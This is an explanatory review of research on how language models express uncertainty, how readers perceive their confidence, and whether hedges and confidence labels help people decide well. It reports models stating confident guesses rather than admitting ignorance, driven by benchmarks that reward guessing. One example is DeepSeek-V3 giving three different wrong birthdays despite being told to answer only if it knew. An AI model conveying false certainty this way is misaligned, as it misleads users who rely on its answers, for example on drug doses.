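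Yona, Geva and Matias also propose redefining "hallucination", which usually means a plausible falsehood from a language model, as a *confident* error. A properly hedged wrong answer would then no longer be a hallucination, but it would still be wrong. If the man is wrongly told that ibuprofen is "probably fine", the hedge protects his kidneys only if it prompts him to ask the pharmacist before taking it.

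On the fifth premise, hedging can't help with mistakes that the model makes consistently. Yona, Geva and Matias call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will fix them. A web search can supply that knowledge, but they argue that the model still needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to determine when its memory is good enough and how far to rely on a web page that conflicts with it.

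They also answer several objections, including that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying and incompetent. They reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a hedge can be attached to a single date or line of code without weakening the whole answer. This could make hedges less irritating, but a company may still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounds surer. Companies do face pressure to hedge less. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", changes that OpenAI attributes to user feedback. Users apparently disliked some kinds of bluntness as well as pointless caveats, so the objection may apply less to well-placed hedges than to routine ones.

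Another objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, in which case better probes could find it. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. A good enough probe would raise AUROC and let a model withhold wrong answers while losing fewer right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that a single signal of truth exists for all rare facts, and point out that current probes often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which researchers trained models to report deliberate rule-breaking, and found that the training did not carry over to factual mistakes. This evidence is about current methods, so a better probe could still appear. If one does, hedges should be based on its predictions instead of on how consistently the model answers, since users care about the truth.

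They can more easily answer the worry that work on hedging will distract developers from making models more accurate. Companies already have strong reasons to do that, and a model that knows more will still have limits it should be open about.

### Why training favours confident answers

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, tends to produce good calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pretraining penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that actually came next. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the continuations it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training is good at making such simple corrections. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy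 well before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers, and less well afterwards.

Later training can distort the model's intrinsic confidence as well as its wording. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fine-tuning often sharpens a model's probabilities, making its most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 12 of 20 repeats before fine-tuning and in 19 of 20 afterwards, without having learned anything about the question. Stating that answer without hedging would then faithfully reflect the model's confidence, but that confidence would be an artefact of training.

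Zhou and colleagues' finding that a reward model marked down hedges suggests that human raters' preferences are one source of the pressure towards confidence. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, point to another source, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the question is someone's birthday, for example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

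"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, which was asked for the birthday of the paper's first author and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Contradictions like these come from guessing, and anyone who asked more than once could easily spot them.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would name a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

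*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. A mistake loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points when it is 0.9. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of 0, where any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used the same principle of deducting points for mistakes.

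The three imaginary chatbots show that the rule rewards well-calibrated confidence that separates good answers from bad ones. On an ordinary exam, each gets 60 points for answering everything, and chatbot B would drop to 45 if it declined the 50 questions on which its confidence is 30%. With a threshold of 0.75, answering everything scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. Chatbot B can instead answer only the questions on which its confidence is 90%, which scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. Chatbot A's confidence is always below the threshold, so it does best by declining every question and scoring 0. Chatbot C, whose confidence is always at least 95%, answers everything and scores −60.

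The argument applies more strongly to "I don't know" than to hedges. A program that checks whether an answer contains the right date will usually give full marks to "I'm not sure, but 15 June", so ordinary exams don't reward hedging, but they don't necessarily penalise it either. Kalai and colleagues proved that the incentive exists and showed that it is widespread, but they didn't train a model under the new rule to see how much its behaviour would change. It remains unknown how much of the models' overconfidence comes from this incentive and how much from raters' preferences.

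### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 edition, including "Express uncertainty". This rule was a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority, so it set a default that users and developers could change. "Do not lie" ranked one level higher. The October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to questions with false or unsupported premises.

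OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. A rule to express uncertainty also doesn't specify which uncertainty to express. A model could follow it by reporting how often it would contradict itself, how likely its answer is to be true, or, least usefully, that AI can make mistakes. The first two differ when the model is consistently wrong, because it rarely contradicts itself but its answer is false. Raters and exams that reward sounding sure also work against the rule, as do updates that remove caveats because users find them tiresome.

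### How well the words match in 2026

Yona, Geva and Matias put the faithfulness scores of current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, about where they were in 2024. Those scores rest on the assumption that models use hedges as people do. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" to mean 90%. A user who learned this could rely on it, as the players in Zhou and colleagues' game learned which of Marvin's phrases to trust.

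Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedging phrase a model uses reflects a consistent level of confidence. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence, measured by resampling, across the sentences containing it. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same phrase in other answers.

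Depending on the model, the predictions missed by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 12 to 29 points on questions from different sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. So if GPT-5's "probably" goes with 70% confidence on one kind of question, a user can't assume that it means close to 70% on another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were not necessarily the most informative. Its phrases all went with nearly the same level of confidence, so the level was easy to predict, but the choice of phrase conveyed little about it. The order of its phrases from least to most confident also changed more between question sets than any other model's did.

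Most of the other models kept their phrases in a fairly stable order. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between the orders on different sets of questions was 0.86, where 1 means identical. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So for users of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more dependable sign than whether the hedge is "probably" or "likely".

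The study includes no Claude models, and OpenAI had already retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT when the study came out. The models were told to hedge, so the results show what they can do when asked and may make their everyday behaviour look better than it is.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

The crudest way to get faithful hedges is to measure the model's confidence from outside, without changing the model. A company could have the model answer each question 20 times, count the contradictions and add a suitable hedge to the reply. This multiplies the computation needed for every answer, so researchers would prefer models that hedge properly the first time.

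Yona, Geva and Matias describe promising results from several methods. *MetaFaith* (2025) prompts a model to reflect on its own uncertainty before it answers. Other researchers fine-tune models on examples of faithful hedging, or adjust a model's internal activity to make its wording more or less certain. Models that reason at length before answering seem to express their confidence better than models that don't, though several studies have found that they make more factual mistakes.

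Fine-tuning a model to hedge is difficult because the examples have to show it hedging on facts it is unsure of, and those facts differ between models and change during training. Suppose an example teaches a model to reply "I'm not sure who wrote *The Dress*". If the model can already name the author, the example trains it to express false doubt. If it can't, the example is right only until the model learns the fact elsewhere. A fixed set of examples can therefore teach a model how to express doubt more easily than when to express it. One solution is to keep measuring the model's confidence and rewriting the examples during training, but this is slow and expensive.

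Before a model is released, tuning it to be helpful and safe may also make its probabilities more extreme, which would remove some of the information needed to hedge well. Yona, Geva and Matias call for training methods that preserve this information, but do not offer one.

A single level of confidence also doesn't tell the user what to do about the doubt. A model may be unsure because it never learned a fact or because the question is ambiguous. If it tells the man with the headache "I don't remember the maximum dose", he can check the packet, but if it says "It depends on how often you take it", he can supply the missing detail himself. To choose between these replies, the model would have to identify why it is unsure as well as how unsure it is.

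It is also hard to confirm that the training worked. A model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, without using its own confidence. It would still look faithful on a test full of obscure people, because models are usually unsure about them. To detect the shortcut, researchers would need questions where the shortcut fails, such as those about obscure facts that the model reliably gets right, or famous facts on which its answers keep changing.

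## How sure people think the model is

Readers cannot see a model's intrinsic confidence, so they form an impression of it from the text, their existing beliefs about AI, and any confidence label beside the answer. This perceived confidence includes both how sure the model seems and how likely its answer seems to be right. A model that seems sure usually also seems likely to be right, but not always. A man asking a chatbot about his headache might think it sounds certain but give its answer only an even chance of being right, because it once gave his sister bad advice. Most experiments measure only one of these two judgments.

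Perceived confidence can be badly wrong even when the model's own confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose chatbot B, the imaginary one that was rightly 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest, writes all 100 answers in the same fluent style and never mentions these percentages, so readers judge each answer 85% likely to be right. Only 60 are right, so the readers' calibration error is 0.25, while the chatbot's is still 0. The readers' AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the chatbot. Reading more carefully would not help them find the doubtful answers, because nothing in the text marks them.

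### Two gaps between models and readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both differences with real models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers measured a model's intrinsic confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

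In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The model had not been told to hedge. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions alone, so they had to rely largely on the explanations. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the explanations' wording matched the model's confidence.

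| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the models' own confidence was a much better guide. The gap between readers' calibration error and the model's varied more across models. Readers greatly overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but with GPT-4o mini their calibration error was only slightly larger than that of the model, which was itself underconfident.

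The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. The researchers wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew from experience that the chatbot is usually right would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because readers and models were compared on the same answers.

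For the second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and to give a long explanation or a short one. They also made a version with no explanation. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer and when its explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, but the extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A language model can write 115 words in support of any option, so length is a less sensible cue than it can be with people, who often know a subject if they can say a lot about it.

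Steyvers and colleagues then used ratings they had already collected to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could keep only the ratings where the wording fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In these ratings, the discrimination gap was between a third and two thirds smaller than with default explanations. Readers can evidently use information about a model's uncertainty, so much of the gap arises because default explanations leave it out.

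The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than 0.59. When told to explain why they were not sure, the models also often added reasons for doubt, and in one example GPT-3.5 ended by naming a different option as the correct answer. Readers may have responded to these reasons as much as to the words "I am not sure". In a third experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

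Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Participants who correctly doubted an answer had only their own knowledge to rely on, and on these questions it was usually worse than the model's.

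Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models with fairly good intrinsic confidence write such assured explanations. Raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may teach models to sound convincing. Also, once a model has written "The answer is A", the most likely continuation may be an argument for A, even if A was only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

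### Evidence from newer models

All three models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from India's engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but generally not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

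The groups saw different kinds of explanation, but all of them were too trusting, judging 57% to 66% of the answers to be right when only half were. Their verdicts were correct 54% of the time when they saw only the answer and at most 60% of the time with an explanation. When half the answers are right, this percentage equals the AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict, so it is directly comparable to the 0.59 and 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found. With 25 people in each group, the differences between kinds of explanation are uncertain, but accuracy was low in every group. R1 dates from early 2025, so we still lack a result for the leading models of late 2026.

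Newer models' mistakes may be less obvious but also rarer, which would make high perceived confidence more accurate. If readers judge every answer 85% likely to be right and the model improves from 60% right to 85% right, their calibration error disappears, even though they still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models could therefore close the calibration gap without narrowing the discrimination gap.

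A gap can also shrink because the model's own confidence gets worse. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Both studies used the confidence that models state when asked, so their results can't simply replace the token probabilities in the table above.

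### What people expect of machines

People also judge a machine's confidence without verbal cues. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers described the agent as either a person or a robot, but generated its choices and response times using the same rules in both cases. After each choice, participants rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100.

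People rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. When the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm", the averages were 57 and 48. The averages were closer, at 63 and 59, on a quiz about which of two countries has more people. When the task was naming the emotion on a face, there was no overall difference. The researchers suspected that people expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at reading faces, and that this expectation shapes how confident the machine seems.

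Researchers tested whether people's beliefs about an algorithm's accuracy affect how confident they think it is. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then secretly made the two equally accurate and asked for confidence ratings. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 59 to 55. The effect is small, but the researchers had changed only the participants' experience of the algorithms, so it shows that beliefs about accuracy influence perceived confidence. This may partly explain why people treat a chatbot's plain statements as confident.

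In the same experiments, people judged agents to be more confident when they chose faster. A chatbot starts answering easy and hard questions almost equally fast, so its speed could make it seem sure of everything. This is a guess, since the agents weren't chatbots and wrote nothing. In a conversation, wording might matter much more than speed or expectations.

A familiar brand name may also affect how readily people accept an answer. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, people accepted more answers labelled "ChatGPT" than "Computer". The difference was clearest on simple arithmetic problems. The label did not significantly affect how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

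### What "85% confident" means to people

A company could display the model's confidence beside each answer instead of relying on wording and expectations. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the University of Copenhagen and Meta, examines how people in the United States react to such displays. The researchers first interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question on the side effects of a drug. Some mock-ups used the labels "high confidence" and "low confidence", and others used the percentages 85% and 30%.

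All eight participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview. This table lists four of the meanings and applies each to an imaginary ten-sentence answer about ibuprofen.

| What "85% confident" might mean | What the man with the headache would conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong, so he should check if a mistake would be serious |
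| 85% of the answer is right | One or two of the ten sentences are wrong, and he needs to find out which |
| The answer is 85% faithful to its source | The answer is mostly what the source says, but the source may be wrong |
| The AI has already checked the answer | He has no need to check it again |

The last meaning is the most dangerous. One participant said that if a chatbot were very confident, she would know it had "double-checked", and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Another would treat the same 85% label quite differently, using confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is closer to what designers of such labels intend.

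Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, especially on complicated or serious questions. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the AI had arrived at them. That objection is reasonable, because if a company just asks the model for a percentage, the number may be a poor guide to the model's internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions often report higher confidence and are worse calibrated than models without that training. Prompts that encouraged confidence raised the numbers without making them match the model's internal confidence any better. Telling users that "85%" means "right 85 times in 100" would remove the ambiguity, but the explanation could be false unless the company had checked the figure against the model's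 record.

A sample of eight young people can show that confidence has several meanings, but not how common each one is. For their second study, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. They asked when people would want to know that a chatbot was not confident and how they check its answers, but not what confidence means. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know that the chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play.

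Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common ways people checked an answer. They more often searched online, looked at the sources the chatbot gave, or read what others had written about the topic. People may not think to ask for a confidence rating, or may doubt that it would be worth much. Either way, a rating would have to appear automatically to reach most users.

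Almost everyone in the survey (95%) reported checking answers sometimes but not always, while 39 people said they never checked and 14 said they always did. People probably check less than they report, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment claimed to have read linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on them.

### What labels did in a large experiment

Warren and colleagues' third study measured how the displays affected 5,151 American adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block in a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. For labetalol, the wrong version gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

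Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw it with one of these additions:

- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label below the answer
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure, such as "Plant experts agree"

The researchers displayed high and low confidence labels with both right and wrong answers, so the labels gave no indication of which answers were right. The experiment therefore measures whether people respond to a label, but not whether an accurate label would help them spot mistakes.

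Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The marked confidence level accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. If people had taken "30%" or "low confidence" at face value, they would surely have rated those answers nearer to 2, "mostly inaccurate". The kind of display made no significant difference to the effect of confidence level on ratings.

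Whether an answer was true also had little effect on people's ratings. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The confidence displays, which were unrelated to whether the answers were true, changed ratings by about as much. People were slightly more sceptical of the medical answers, which averaged 3.60, than of the others. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how much high or low confidence changed the ratings, although they suggest that the displays had less effect on medical questions.

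Trust differed slightly between the displays. People trusted simple labels and source icons most and percentages least, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. People may have trusted percentages less because "85%" implies a 15% chance of error, while "high confidence" doesn't specify one. If so, low trust would be a poor reason for a company to avoid percentages, since they give people more information about the risk of error.

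The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Among people who had seen a confidence display, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Most people had already thought the answer fairly accurate, which may explain why learning that it was wrong surprised them more and changed their trust more. Trust no longer differed between kinds of display, which makes sense because participants no longer needed the display to judge the answer's accuracy.

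Participants who had seen a high-confidence display lost more trust overall (0.57 points) than those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly. But the high-confidence display also made people view the chatbot more favourably at first, so that group would have lost more trust even if both groups had ended at the same level. The paper compares the groups' changes in trust, not their final ratings, so it doesn't rule this out. The effect of the display did differ between right and wrong answers, which is some evidence that people penalise confident errors more, but the difference was small.

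About 4,100 people saw some kind of confidence display, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but the design could have. Each participant saw only one answer, so someone who read "low confidence" had no "high confidence" answer to compare it with and couldn't tell whether the label was unusual or appeared on everything. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, each person rated 40 answers, some "sure" and some "not sure", and the wording strongly affected the ratings. Participants may have noticed the contrast, or "I am not sure" at the start of an answer may be more noticeable than a label below it. The models in those experiments had also often written out reasons for the uncertainty.

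The people shown the screenshots also had no decision to make. They had not asked the question, would not be taking the labetalol, and gained nothing by judging the answer correctly. The interviewees had described confidence as a way to decide how much checking to do, but people in the experiment had nothing to check. A small average difference can also reflect a useful effect on a few people. The average would differ by 0.15 points if 15 people in 100 rated an answer one point lower and the other 85 ignored the label. The label would have been worth displaying if those 15 were about to take a wrong dose and rang a pharmacist instead.

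## Whether hedged answers lead people to better decisions

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows whether a hedge changes what people do, because participants had to give a final answer to each question, unlike the people who rated Warren and colleagues' screenshots.

### A 2023 experiment with medical questions

The experiment ran in September 2023 with workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The replies were almost unaltered answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a chatbot that searches the web, had given that July. A careful reader could spot some of its mistakes. When asked whether Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, it answered no, but then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort contains a steroid.

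Of the 404 participants, 104 saw the replies without hedges. Another 92 saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", on four of the eight replies, and 94 saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…", on four. The remaining 114 saw no replies. Everyone could search the web.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
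| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

(The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall accuracy is not exactly the average of the two rows below it.)

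Compared with answers without hedges, first-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant. The gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges produced smaller differences in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

People who never saw the AI still did best. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged replies, so the AI had mostly replaced a better source. The first-person hedges restored most of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI, but people still accepted about half of its wrong answers.

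It is less clear how the hedges did this. People in the first-person group also did better when the AI was wrong but didn't hedge. They answered 43.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Warnings about particular replies wouldn't explain that difference. Perhaps a system that often says "I'm not sure" makes people warier of everything it says. The first-person group may also have happened to include better searchers.

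The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hedge is weak too. Kim and colleagues compared them directly and found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. On individual replies, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, cutting agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that hedging can help, but little reason to prefer "I'm not sure" to "It's not clear".

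### Why the AI's accuracy matters

Half of the system's replies were wrong, a much higher error rate than people would usually encounter in practice. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 85% of Steyvers and colleagues' larger sample of trivia questions correctly. When half the answers are wrong, becoming more suspicious of all of them does no harm on average, because people avoid about one mistake for each right answer they reject. It does harm when most answers are right, because people then reject more right answers than wrong ones.

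Let *q* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose a hedge lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept by *a*, and the share of right answers that they accept by *b*. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, and anyone who rejects a right answer ends up with the wrong one. The share of questions people get right therefore changes by

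(1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*

If *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, people respond to hedges three times as strongly when the answer is wrong. When the AI is right on 50 questions out of 100, the hedges prevent 7.5 mistakes and cause 2.5, a net gain of 5 points. When it is right on 90, they prevent 1.5 mistakes and cause 4.5, a net loss of 3 points. The gain falls to zero when *q* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 0.75.

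Kim and colleagues' results give two different estimates of *a* and *b*. Comparing the first-person group with the group that saw no hedges gives an *a* of about 0.15 and a *b* slightly below zero, since people with hedges accepted right answers marginally more often. On those figures, hedging would help at any level of accuracy. But it is hard to see why hedges would make people accept more right answers, so the negative *b* is probably noise. Comparing hedged with unhedged replies inside the same group gives a less flattering picture:

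- First-person hedges cut acceptance by about 8 points for wrong replies and 3 for right ones, so the gain would disappear once the AI was right roughly 70% of the time.
- Impersonal hedges cut acceptance by 15 points for wrong replies and 12 for right ones, so the gain would disappear at 57%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would cost people about 9 points of accuracy.

The hedges in the experiment were placed at random, so people who did better than chance at choosing which ones to heed were using other information, such as their own knowledge, a web search or a flaw they noticed in an explanation.

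The formula counts every mistake equally, but people often shouldn't. The man with the headache could damage his kidneys if he wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe, but would only have a headache for the evening if he wrongly believes that it is unsafe. In the example with *q* = 0.9, the hedges cause three mistakes for each one they prevent. They are still worth having if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is often true for drug interactions but not for film credits.

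The formula also overstates the benefit of hedging when a question has more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. On the exam questions Steyvers and colleagues used, people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only about half the time. At that rate, the break-even accuracy in the example would fall from 75% to 60%.

A real chatbot wouldn't have to hedge at random. If people react equally strongly to every hedge and ignore its absence, hedging helps with yes-or-no questions if and only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. That is a hard standard for words like "probably" to meet. If a chatbot says "probably" only when it has a 70% chance of being right, the hedge is perfectly calibrated, but someone who responds by choosing the opposite answer will be wrong 70% of the time. It is more sensible to keep the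 answer for now and check it if the stakes justify the trouble.

### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, published in September 2026, shows that much depends on where the hedges fall. In the puzzle it studies, a person describes a piece and an AI (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks one and places it, usually out of the person's sight. The participants, who all lived in the United Kingdom, rated how confident the AI sounded and said whether, after each move, they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction.

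Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The first used the AI's original messages, which were vague and often just repeated the person's words. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth added hedges to those descriptions. In the third, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's own estimates, which the researchers had asked for separately, were spread over many pieces. The fifth kept the vague messages but showed the board.

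The last two columns of the table use the acceptance rates to calculate the share of moves that people would handle appropriately, by accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. One column uses the AI's actual accuracy of about 36%, and the other assumes the AI was right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Handled well, AI 36% right | Handled well, AI 90% right |
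|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% | 73% |
| Descriptions | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% | 75% |
| Descriptions, hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% | 73% |
| Descriptions, the AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% | 59% |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% | 65% |

Hedges worked well when they appeared only on wrong moves. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% of the same moves when they saw descriptions alone. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. They also accepted right moves less often, by 5 percentage points, even though none of those moves had a hedge. This drop could be due to chance.

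No real system can hedge this way, since that would require knowing which of its answers were wrong. The AI's own hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on errors. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were errors. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. People also accepted more of the errors that the AI did not hedge (62%, up from 56%), possibly because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

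More than half of the AI's own hedges were on wrong moves, yet people made slightly worse decisions with them than with descriptions alone. This happened because people did not react equally strongly to every hedge. They had been accepting nearly all of the right moves that the AI flagged, so acceptance of those moves had more room to fall. The 49% figure is weak evidence by itself because it rests on only 13 moves, and the overall difference between the AI's hedges and no hedges was not significant. The safer conclusion is that the AI's own hedges had no detectable benefit and did clearly worse than hedges placed with knowledge of the answers.

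Newer models would not have solved the problem. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and calculated what would happen if each model hedged on the half of its moves it was least certain about. Across the three models, this rule would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. GPT-5.5 picked the right piece about two thirds of the time, so even at the most favourable of these rates, it would hedge on about 27 right moves and 23 wrong ones in every 100.

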